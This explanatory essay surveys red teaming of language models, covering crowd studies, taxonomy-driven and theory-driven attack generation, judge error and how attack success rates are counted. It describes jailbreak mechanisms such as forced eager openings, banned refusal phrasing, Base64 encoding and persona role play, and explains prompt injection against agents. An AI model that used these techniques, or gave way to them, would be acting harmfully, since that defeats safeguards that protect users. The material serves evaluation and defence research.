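# Mechanism-driven and crowdsourced red teaming as ways to find model failures

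## What red teaming looks for and how results are counted

Red teaming an AI model means trying to make it fail before someone else does. Testers act as adversaries, writing inputs meant to draw out harmful, false or forbidden behaviour, and report what they find to the people who can fix the model. The name comes from the United States military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes Cold War simulations of the 1960s in which a red team played the attacker and a blue team defended and closed the gaps. Computer security adopted the practice, as did the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, later on. Verma and colleagues compare ordinary evaluation to running existing software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them.

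### Failures, failure modes and faults

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that may grant refunds only within 30 days of purchase. A customer writes that the manager has already approved a late refund, and the chatbot grants one on an order four months old. That reply is a failure, which is one observed output or action that breaks the stated requirements of the developer or the user. Other customers mention a phone call with head office or an email from the owner, and they get late refunds too. These replies all belong to one failure mode, a class of failures that share a cause or pattern, because each time the chatbot accepted a claim of permission it could not check. The fault is the underlying weakness, perhaps a learned tendency to accept any statement about the business as true. One fault can cause several failure modes. The same tendency might lead the chatbot to give a customer's address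 to anyone who claims to be the courier.

Testers observe only failures and infer failure modes by grouping them. The underlying fault usually remains a hypothesis, because a language model has no line of source code to which an engineer can trace a bad reply. A developer who blocks the words "manager approved" removes some failures but leaves the failure mode in place.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack that recur in red teaming. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone who is usually not the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and gets the model to act against the user's wishes. The main targets are agents, which are models that browse, run code or send messages on someone's behalf. An attack found on one model or task transfers if it also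 succeeds on another. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on contests held by the security company Gray Swan, Zou said that 15 to 50% of attacks transferred between models.

### Three ways of choosing what to try

A red team cannot try every input, so it has to choose which ones to test. Mechanism-driven red teaming derives its attacks from a taxonomy, a written specification or a hypothesis about why the model fails. A tester of the shop's chatbot might write attacks on each clause of the refund policy, or guess that the model accepts claims of authority and pose as managers, police officers and system administrators. Verma and colleagues note that a taxonomy sorted by harm (hate speech, privacy leaks) suits a policymaker who wants to know how ready a model is in each category, but is less useful to an engineer looking for the point where development went wrong. Lin, Mu and colleagues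 (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, instead sort attacks by the capability they exploit, such as a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. This is closer to what software engineers call a fault model, an explicit statement of the kinds of fault that a set of tests should reveal.

In crowdsourced red teaming, many people attack a model with little direction, in return for wages, prizes or bounties. The organisers decide what counts as a success and how much it pays, but leave the methods to the participants. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reported that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

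In automated search, a program generates attacks, scores the model's replies and uses the scores to generate better attacks. Lin and colleagues describe any such program by three choices: the space of inputs it may explore, the goal it scores against, and the operation that turns one candidate into the next. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained as an attacker through self-play, in which models compete with one another during training. OpenAI's reason for building it was that other approaches to red teaming did not scale. However, in the literature up to 2024 that Lin and colleagues surveyed, search methods often lacked diversity. They suggest that strategies found by people could guide the search, and that people could generalise new strategies from its results.

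Top-down red teaming starts from a list of harms or causes, while bottom-up red teaming starts from whatever people find and sorts it afterwards. Mechanism-driven testing is top-down and an open contest is mostly bottom-up. A search program can work through a list of forbidden behaviours or explore more freely. Real programmes mix the two approaches. In its 2026 system card, a report on pre-release tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions crowd workers for adversarial testing, automated evaluations, outside experts and a bug bounty.

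### The 2022 crowd study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early crowd experiment that was much larger than its predecessors. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, paid most of them $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. The workers saw a short list of example topics but could choose their own. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances per turn to catch a bad reply and also produced training data. After each conversation, the worker rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The experiment collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types.

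About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so most of the data came from a small group. The crowd also missed some types of attack. The models had trained partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw no attack that asked for malicious code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, had found that a model would misbehave when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data contained no attacks of that type. Someone working from a list of attack types would have tried both. But when reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks under 20 topic labels, "Other" was among the common choices, which suggests that a fixed list would also have missed some attacks. Ganguli and colleagues described red teaming guided by a taxonomy as the alternative to their method and thought combining the two might be worthwhile. They left to future work a comparison with automated methods,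 which Perez and colleagues had introduced that same year.

### The judge

In red teaming, whatever decides whether an output counts as a failure is usually called a judge, and software testers call it an oracle. It may be a person, a program or another model. Human judges disagree more than one might expect. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would give. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49, and then leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55.

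An automated judge can report a failure that didn't happen (a false positive) or miss one that did (a false negative). *JailMeter* (2026) reports both kinds of error on the same set of responses to jailbreak attempts. One judge, StrongREJECT, flagged only 25.7% of the responses that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Another, JailbreakRadar, flagged 98.6% of them, but only 29.1% of all the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks. A red team using JailbreakRadar would therefore have reported more than three times as many jailbreaks as there were.

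These figures describe a particular set-up, so knowing which judge was used isn't enough to know how accurate it was. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on the same dataset and found StrongREJECT second best. StrongREJECT's combined score for precision and recall implies that it caught at least 74% of the successes. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Mu used a different model to apply the rubric, or a different cut-off score.

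### Attack success rate

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated denominator, and it depends heavily on which denominator is used. Suppose ten people test the shop's chatbot on five scenarios (a late refund, a stranger's address and so on), and each makes ten attempts at each scenario. Of the 500 attempts, 20 succeed. Four people account for all 20, and four of the five scenarios yield at least one success. The success rate is therefore 4% when counted by attempt, 40% by tester and 80% by scenario.

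| Denominator | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 of 500 | 4% |
| People with at least one success | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 4 of 5 | 80% |

All three rates are correct. The first suggests how often a single attempt succeeds, the second how many people would succeed with 50 attempts each, and the third how much of what was tested at least one person can break. Zou's summary of the Gray Swan contest similarly reports both a 100% attack success rate and one policy violation in every 25 chats. The 100% must refer to a larger unit than the chat. A Gray Swan leaderboard for its challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute divides by chats. It lists 1,613 breaks in 110,089 chats, or 1.47%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, in its "thinking" mode.

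Success rates per scenario rise with the number of tries, whatever the quality of the attack. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined an older comparison on Llama 2, a model from 2023, in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent another set of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model with no jailbreak, drew 50 responses to each under a very random setting, and reached 83%.

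Developers' own figures have the same problem. In May 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser, where professional red teamers had made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. As VentureBeat explains, 31.5% of single attempts succeeded with the model's thinking on and the safeguards off, while a separate per-scenario rate counts the environments where at least one attempt succeeded. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 that spring was a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, against known attacks on connectors to outside services. This score and Anthropic's rates cannot be converted into each other. Even a clearly stated rate can leave out how many scenarios had a successful attack. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded under its improved safeguards,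 but readers cannot work out from that rate how many environments were breached at least once.

Errors by the judge feed into all of this. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = (true positive rate × a) + (false positive rate × (1 − a)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs differently on them. On the first system, it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failed attacks. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. When true rates are low, false positives can outnumber real successes. The best judge in Mu's study had a false positive rate of 5.8% on one dataset. At that rate, an attack that really works 1% of the time would have a measured success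 rate of nearly 7%.

A program that keeps trying until an automated judge flags a reply as harmful will eventually find a harmless reply that the judge flags by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open-weight models, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed in 1,437 cases, about 22%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate, which resamples a request with random changes to its characters, fell to last place after correction for false positives. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these outputs. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was 88.3% accurate on one of Mu's datasets. The two results are compatible because Mu's dataset includes plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, while the balanced sample contains only replies that a judge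 had already flagged as harmful. That makes the sample a harsh test, but a relevant one, because automated search produces such replies in bulk.

None of this matters much when the aim is only to show that a failure can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such red teaming from their criticism because one confirmed example is enough proof, however many attempts it took.

### Many successes, one failure mode

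A success rate also doesn't measure the variety of failures found. Some workers in the 2022 study used a fill-in template that asked for an insulting term for a chosen target, beginning with a chosen letter. Paying workers by the task rewarded this. With 25 targets and 20 letters, the template yields 500 attacks. If all of them work, the red team has 500 successes but probably only one failure mode. A team that found five unrelated weaknesses once each would have only five successes, despite finding more failure modes. Repetition is still a problem. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reported in November 2026 that training agents on more prompt injection attacks had made them easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated.

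### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues complained that "we red-teamed the model" can mean almost anything. A US executive order had mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying who should do it, on what, or what should follow. They compared six public exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found that purpose, target, setting and consequences all varied. Crowds working under time pressure kept to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce and could miss harder ones. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. They concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people more than they protect them.

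Six cases is a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues grant that companies may test more, and better, than they disclose. They object to using the term "red teaming" as a guarantee, and later writers have raised the same objection. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that people still promote the practice as a panacea and that it has moved away from the methods of cybersecurity.

A useful account of a red-teaming method has to say what share of the failures that matter it finds, whether it finds new kinds of failure or more of the known ones, and how much money, working time and computation it uses. The choice of units matters as much for these expenses as it does for the success rate. For example, if the 500 insults cost $5,000 to collect, the price was $10 per failure but $5,000 per failure mode.

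## Attacks built from taxonomies and written safety claims

A red team that works from a taxonomy decides in advance what it will test, so it knows what it skipped. It divides the possible tests into the cells of a grid, writes or generates tests for every cell, runs them and reports the results cell by cell. For the shop's chatbot, the rows might be rules it must keep, such as refusing late refunds and protecting customers' addresses. The columns might be ways of pressing it to break them, such as a plain request, a claim of authority or an invented emergency. With four rules and three kinds of pressure, the grid would have twelve cells. After running ten tests in each, the team might report that when testers claimed authority, the chatbot broke the refund rule in six of the ten tests and the address rule in none. A crowd attacking freely might find the same weakness, but someone would have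 to sort its attacks into a grid afterwards to see which combinations it hadn't tried.

One axis of this grid is a taxonomy of harm, which sorts tests by what goes wrong. The other is a taxonomy of mechanism, which sorts them by how the input works on the model. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) calls these categories hazards and attacks, and treats them as independent. For example, a role play can be used to request private data or instructions for violence, and a request for private data can be written as a role play, in code or in plain words.

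### Taxonomies of harm

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, built HARM, a system that generates test questions from a taxonomy of harms. They began with eight broad categories, such as privacy, crime and misinformation. For bias they used an existing list of demographic terms, and GPT-4 drew up similar lists for the other seven. The finished taxonomy had 2,255 descriptors at its lowest level. They combined it with six styles of questioning, including direct questions, role play and questions with a false premise. GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote the questions, while a sampling rule favoured descriptors that had few questions so far. This produced 128,766 tests spread almost evenly over the taxonomy.

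Zhang and colleagues put 24,250 of the questions to six small open models of the time and had GPT-3.5-turbo rate the answers for safety. Two of the models, Vicuna-7B and Zephyr-7B, differed by only about two points overall on a 100-point scale, but Vicuna scored 82 to Zephyr's 66 on crime, and Zephyr scored 84 to Vicuna's 75 on misinformation. A developer deciding what to retrain needs the category scores, because the overall average hides these differences.

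To show that working from the top down reaches more unusual cases, Zhang and colleagues compared their HARM tests with BeaverTails, a dataset whose makers collected prompts first and categorised them later. They sorted all 148 BeaverTails prompts labelled as self-harm under their own descriptors. Most fell under a few descriptors, mainly suicide, and almost none involved emotional harm. HARM had about 10,000 self-harm prompts, spread across all the descriptors.

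The comparison does reveal a gap in BeaverTails, but it overstates HARM's advantage. Tests generated evenly from a list will cover that list better than tests from elsewhere, and 10,000 prompts will cover more than 148. The descriptors also overlap. The roughly 90 for self-harm include both "self-loathing" and "extreme self-loathing", which are unlikely to expose separate weaknesses. Above all, Zhang and colleagues compared the spread of prompts, not failures, so the comparison does not show whether models did worse on the behaviours that BeaverTails had neglected.

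The size of the cells also affects the success rate. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the security vendor Enkrypt AI, counted a category as broken if at least one prompt in it succeeded. By that rule, its prompts broke more than 27 of 32 sub-categories of harm, or over 84%. When the paper divided the same harms into 279 finer categories, the same prompts and models gave a count of more than 58, or over 21%. A developer could therefore report a much lower rate by using smaller cells.

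### Taxonomies of mechanism

Maple and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for version 0.7 of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. They published it in February 2026. It covers attacks that consist of a single prompt, and it has four families:

- changes of spelling or wording that keep the meaning
- requests hidden in an encoding or a format
- open instructions to drop the rules or adopt a persona
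- prompts that work through the arrangement of their parts

These contain eight categories and seventeen "leaves", the lowest-level mechanisms. Maple and colleagues built the tree by searching papers and practitioners' collections from 2015 to 2025, drafting a hierarchy, sorting the known attacks into it, and revising it whenever an attack fitted two places or none.

They set six requirements for a taxonomy that has to support a benchmark. It should cover only prompts, divide first by mechanism, assign each prompt to exactly one leaf, use one criterion at each split, define every category by prompts that someone can run, and span the major families. The rule of one leaf per prompt has the largest consequences. It prevents a single success from being counted more than once and lets two organisations label the same prompt the same way. New leaves can be added without moving old prompts, so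 a change in a leaf's success rate from one year to the next is more likely to reflect a change in the model than a change in how prompts are classified.

When a prompt combines several techniques and none clearly dominates, Maple and colleagues leave it for a later version. They also exclude multi-turn conversations, attacks in other languages, and prompt injections that arrive through documents or tools. These exclusions make measurement cleaner, but attackers have no reason to avoid what was left out.

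Even inside these limits, "coverage" can mean several things. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), released in October, includes attacks from at least one leaf in each of the eight categories. This covers every category, but up to nine of the seventeen leaves could still be untested. Separately, Maple and colleagues had withheld comparative results from version 0.7 because nobody had yet measured how the judges' errors varied by type of attack. If a judge often misreads replies written in code, for example, the encoding cells will look safer or more dangerous than they are.

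### People working to a scheme

The one-leaf rule excludes more when people combine techniques more often, and in one structured challenge they usually combined them. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students worked in groups on assigned tasks from a list of nine, such as eliciting gender bias or extracting a hidden word. The researchers then labelled each conversation by technique, using a taxonomy with seven families of mechanism that they had refined based on the attacks. Of the 1,364 conversations, 185 (13.6%) succeeded. Most conversations needed more than one label. The counts by family, plus two extra categories for automated triggers and for no technique, total 2,457, an average of 1.8 per conversation.

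Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for what Giarrusso and colleagues call data poisoning, which here means planting false or harmful material earlier in the conversation. Requests that used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 cases (6.4%). These differences are hard to attribute to the mechanisms because the labels overlap, the students chose their own techniques, and one task was so easy (48% of attempts succeeded) that it skewed the totals. Averages by family can also hide effective techniques. Attacks that give the model conflicting goals succeeded 11.9% of the time overall, but one technique in that family, dictating how the model's answer should begin, succeeded 31.1% of the time when students combined it with others.

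This challenge had no unguided group, so we can't tell whether guidance widened coverage. The organisers also guided the students by task, not by technique, and the students used the techniques very unevenly. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the conversations.

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) controlled more of what testers tried by having software write each tester's instructions, filling a template with random values. The instructions could specify which rule to make the model break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. Testers chose the topic themselves. They were paid hourly, so they had less reason than the crowdworkers of 2022 to repeat an easy attack. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 dialogues with a Google model.

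Weidinger and colleagues then compared their dialogues with those from two looser exercises, the 2022 crowd study and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and with conversations that real users had flagged as unsatisfactory. They took up to 4,000 dialogues from each source, grouped them by meaning into twenty clusters and counted how many fell into each. STAR's dialogues were no more widely spread than those from the looser exercises. The three largest clusters for each source held 56% of the STAR dialogues, 52% of those from 2022 and 43% of those from DEF CON. The paper's abstract credits STAR with improved coverage, but the counts show only a change in subject matter. STAR's dialogues were mostly about gender, race and medicine, as the instructions intended, while the 2022 crowd had drifted towards crime and explicit fiction.

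Even this comparison is rough, since the three exercises used different models and Weidinger and colleagues did not run an unguided version of their own. Within the target area, guidance did spread attacks evenly across demographic groups, except for a few for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. This led to a finding that a less balanced set could easily have missed. The combination of race and gender made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, though neither did alone. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men.

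The results also depended on the raters. Raters from the targeted group judged that 50% of the dialogues they saw broke the hate speech rule, compared with 41% for other raters. An evenly filled grid can therefore still undercount failures in some cells if the wrong people rate them.

### What an even grid can miss

Weidinger and colleagues warn that reliable figures for every cell in a two-way grid require a sample that grows with the number of rows times the number of columns. MLCommons used 1,200 baseline prompts covering twelve risk categories for its version 0.5 benchmark. Crossing those twelve categories with the seventeen mechanisms of version 0.7 gives 204 cells. Six tests per cell would require 1,224 tests, about as many as the baseline prompts in version 0.5.

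Now suppose that tests succeed in only four cells, and only one time in ten there. The chance that six independent tests reveal a given weak cell is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. On average the team will find about two of the four, and it has only a 5% chance of finding them all. It will record an average of 2.4 successes in 1,224 tests, a success rate of 0.2%, although an attacker who knew the weak cells would succeed 10% of the time.

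| Tests per cell | Total tests | Chance of finding a cell where 10% of tests succeed | Chance of finding a cell where 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,224 | 47% | 6% |
| 29 | 5,916 | 95% | 25% |
| 299 | 60,996 | 95% or more | 95% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tests in a cell are independent, and six rewordings of one prompt are closer to a single test. Adding ten languages as a third dimension would turn 204 cells into 2,040, which is one reason software testers often cover every pair of values instead of every combination. HARM already has this problem, because its 2,255 descriptors and six questioning styles make 13,530 combinations, and the 24,250 questions that Zhang and colleagues ran average fewer than two for each. Those are far too few to show that a model is safe on any one combination, though the full set is plenty for comparing eight broad categories.

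In this example, 98% of an even grid's tests go to cells where nothing is wrong. A crowd would find the four weak cells much sooner if it happened to favour them, but would never find them if it avoided them. A sensible compromise is to test every cell lightly, then concentrate the remaining tests around the first successful attacks. Some automated searches do something similar with an archive of labelled cells. The first pass can still miss a weak cell, so some of the later tests should go to cells that have produced nothing.

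### Testing a developer's own claims

Testers can also derive cells from a developer's system card instead of a researcher's taxonomy, by treating each statement in the card as a specification. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) did this for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in October 2026, using a method called LEST. It covered three areas: mental health and self-harm, violent and otherwise harmful content, and fairness and bias.

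A program picked 178 candidate statements from the two system cards, and three researchers judged 56 of them to be safety claims. The researchers then checked whether someone could confirm or contradict each claim by prompting the model, and 29 claims passed. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour, or evaluations that an outsider could not repeat.

Moshood and colleagues then compared the claims with 97 "seed" prompts they chose from SORRY-Bench, an existing benchmark of unsafe requests. A prompt matched a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the model's reply would be evidence about the claim, so a shared topic was not enough. Of the 29 testable claims, 17 had at least one matching prompt and 12 had none, even though the benchmark contained prompts in all three areas (mental health, violence and bias). A developer who reported only that its benchmark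 covered these areas would have missed this gap.

The researchers also had to decide what would count as a counterexample to each claim. If a system card states that a model occasionally complies with harmful requests, one more example of compliance does not contradict that statement. For 11 claims, complying with a request the model should have refused would be a counterexample, and 9 of those claims had matching prompts.

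Finally, a program made small edits to the seed prompts to test whether models would still refuse after ordinary changes of wording. The edits included replacing a word with a synonym, adding an adjective, paraphrasing the sentence and naming a different social group. The program could apply several edits in a row, and it discarded results that were ungrammatical or differed too much from the original. The final set had 1,836 variants. Unlike an automated attacker, the program did not use the models' replies to improve the next prompt.

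Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the original 97 prompts, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. On the variants, a majority vote of three automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original and complied with the variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them, or 6.1%. In 159 cases, the edits had removed the original harmful intent, and in most of the others, the model had not really complied. Any method that varies prompts will face this selection effect, because edits that accidentally make a request harmless are the most likely to get an answer. In a sample of 150 variants, 89% had kept the original intent, compared with only 28% of the flagged cases.

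The 19 confirmed failures contradicted 6 of the 9 claims. This count overstates the problem because one failure can contradict several claims. Four of the six contradictions rest on Claude Opus 4.8's only confirmed mental health failure. Six of Claude's eight confirmed failures involved violent or otherwise harmful content and contradicted none of the claims tested, so a red team checking only the system card's claims would have had no reason to record them.

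Some of the matches are also open to dispute. In a passage about Claude's results on a bias benchmark, Anthropic wrote that the model's excessive caution there "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues counted a list of ethnic slurs, given in reply to an unrelated prompt, as a counterexample. Anthropic could fairly answer that the sentence described only the benchmark results. The researchers agreed only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement) on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict. People reviewed only what the automated judges had flagged, so the true number of failures may be higher than 19. Moshood and colleagues list the three remaining claims as "no counterexample observed" rather than as verified.

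LEST is most useful for showing coverage. It separates claims that no prompt can test, claims that nobody has tested, and claims that have withstood some testing, all of which look alike on a system card.

### Can a taxonomy find anything new?

There is good evidence that a taxonomy helps find only the attacks its authors thought of, including the attacks filed under "Other" in the 2022 crowd study. The MLCommons benchmark uses only techniques from existing work, so it can reveal a new mechanism only by accident. Generating prompts automatically doesn't remove this limit. *JailBound* (2026) describes a model trained on about 100,000 examples, relabelled under a taxonomy, to write attacks for any combination of the taxonomy's parts. Such a model can produce combinations that nobody has tried, but only from parts already in the taxonomy.

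The flagged conversations in the STAR comparison are more informative because they came from ordinary use. One cluster, on software and image analysis, contained 426 of the 3,165 flagged conversations. It also contained 11 dialogues from DEF CON, one from the 2022 study and none from STAR, partly because STAR's testers could not upload files. Users flag answers for being unhelpful as well as harmful, so these may not all be safety failures. Still, STAR's instructions had no parameter for file uploads, so checking its grid for empty cells would not have revealed the gap.

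Defenders of taxonomies can reply that an empty or surprising cell is a finding. In STAR, for example, the researchers had thought of both race and gender, but the pattern appeared only when they crossed the two. Similarly, a developer can see which tests to write next from the 12 testable claims without a matching prompt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of published jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, found that most of them take place within a single conversation. Attacks spread over separate sessions or branches of a conversation were rare, even though detecting them requires a defence that can link evidence across sessions. A long unsorted list of attacks would not have revealed this gap.

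An empty cell, however, can mean that nobody tried that combination, that people tried it and the model resisted the attack, or that the combination makes no sense. The gaps in *SoK* reflect what researchers have published and are weak evidence of how models would respond. A report that breaks results down by cell therefore needs to give the number of attempts as well as successes, and should never show a cell with no attempts as 0%.

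The reply works for new combinations of known dimensions, but not for dimensions that nobody has listed. An attack that fits nowhere in the tree is the useful signal of a missing dimension. When Maple and colleagues find one, they first try to sharpen the existing definitions. If that doesn't work, they describe what is new about the attack, look for others that use the same trick, add a trial branch and sort all the attacks again. They keep the branch only if it explains something that the old tree did not. This is a reasonable way to learn from unexpected attacks, but it relies on other sources to find them, such as a contest, a search program or an incident. The one-leaf rule may also delay the recognition of a new mechanism, since it could easily first appear mixed with old ones.

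Testers who find a weak cell in the taxonomy also don't yet know why the model fails there. If role play defeats the privacy rule in 30% of tests, the model may be giving too much weight to the assigned character, failing to recognise private data inside a story, or simply responding to longer prompts. To choose between these explanations, testers need a hypothesis that further attacks could refute.

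## Attacks built from hypotheses about why a model fails

With a theory of why an attack should work, rather than just a list of attacks to try, testers can also predict the results of attacks that nobody has tried, including some that should fail. If the shop's chatbot grants late refunds because it believes whatever customers say about the business, it should also believe a customer who says that the refund period is now 90 days. If it instead gives way to long, insistent messages, an equally long and insistent message with no false claim should work too. A tester can send both messages to check these explanations, either of which could be wrong.

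### Two explanations of jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was an early attempt to derive jailbreaks from a theory. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues suggested two reasons why the refusal training fails. The first, *competing objectives*, lets an attacker write a request so that refusing it would conflict with following instructions or continuing the text plausibly. The second, *mismatched generalization*, occurs when the first stage of training covered an unusual format but the refusal training did not, so the model understands a harmful request in that format but may not refuse it.

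The researchers based some attacks on competing objectives, instructing the model to open its answer with eager agreement, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation, and forbidding the usual wording of refusals. They based others on mismatched generalization, writing requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. They tried 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red teaming, half of them adapted from the 2022 crowd study, and labelled the replies by hand.

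The controls provide the best evidence for the theory because each one keeps the form of an attack but removes the part that should make it work.

| Instruction added to the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open with eager agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Open with a plain greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Avoid the wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |

With only 32 requests, the difference between 22% and 6% is seven successes against two, which could be chance. The difference for the rules about wording, eight successes against none, is much less likely to be chance. The agreeable opening never worked on Claude, so it doesn't support the theory there.

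Mismatched generalization led to a more surprising prediction, that a more capable model could be easier to attack. Base64 requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them. Wei and colleagues expected new abilities to keep creating new weaknesses. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger Claude models can read encodings that weaker ones cannot, but for the prediction to hold, the stronger models must also comply with the harmful requests they decode.

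The strongest attacks combined several techniques. One combination succeeded on 93% of 317 requests to GPT-4 that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks. A role play from a public jailbreak-sharing site succeeded on 86% with GPT-4 but failed every time on Claude, where the best theory-based combination reached 89%. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request in that form. This training did not remove the underlying weaknesses that the theory-based attacks exploited.

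Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, and described their evidence as indirect. Many later writers have used the two explanations as labels. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and refines them into a taxonomy, while *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses them to sort known attacks. Sorting attacks this way reduces the theory to a list of attacks under two headings, since almost any successful jailbreak will fit one of them.

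A test from April 2026 has a similar problem. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) predicted from mismatched generalization that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would resist familiar techniques used separately but not combined. They combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The table alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together 71.4%. These rates match the number of harm categories broken, one of seven and five of seven, so the comparison is smaller than its 70 prompts suggest. The table and the confidence rating together also broke five categories without the persona. The comparison doesn't include the confidence rating alone, which may account for most of the increase.

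Shida and colleagues attribute the result to overload, meaning the model has too many tasks to keep track of safety. They didn't test this explanation, for example by substituting an equally demanding task of another kind. Competing objectives would explain the result just as well, because the table presents a harmful answer as part of a helpful lesson.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

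A theory can also predict ordinary mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, began with the fact that models such as GPT-4 learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would favour likely text even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which for a given question says that

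P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer).

A cipher has one correct decoding. A perfect decoder would give every other answer a first term of zero, so it wouldn't matter how common the answer was. An imperfect decoder gives several answers a first term above zero. Suppose the first term is 10 times as large for the correct answer as for a wrong one, but the wrong answer is a more ordinary sentence, 20 times as likely to occur. The product is then twice as large for the wrong answer.

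McCoy and colleagues tested this and related predictions on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The researchers also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence whose letters had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a popular cipher online. When the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it produced a fluent but unrelated sentence.

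Testers can use such predictions to decide where to look. GPT-4, for example, correctly counted 30 letters, but when there were 29, a number that appears less often in text, it also answered 30. Someone testing the shop's chatbot might therefore try a return of 29 items, a test that a taxonomy of harms would be unlikely to suggest.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), stresses that these claims concern which tasks are harder, not what models cannot do. Equal accuracy on likely and unlikely answers would refute them, but a better prompt that raises accuracy everywhere would not.

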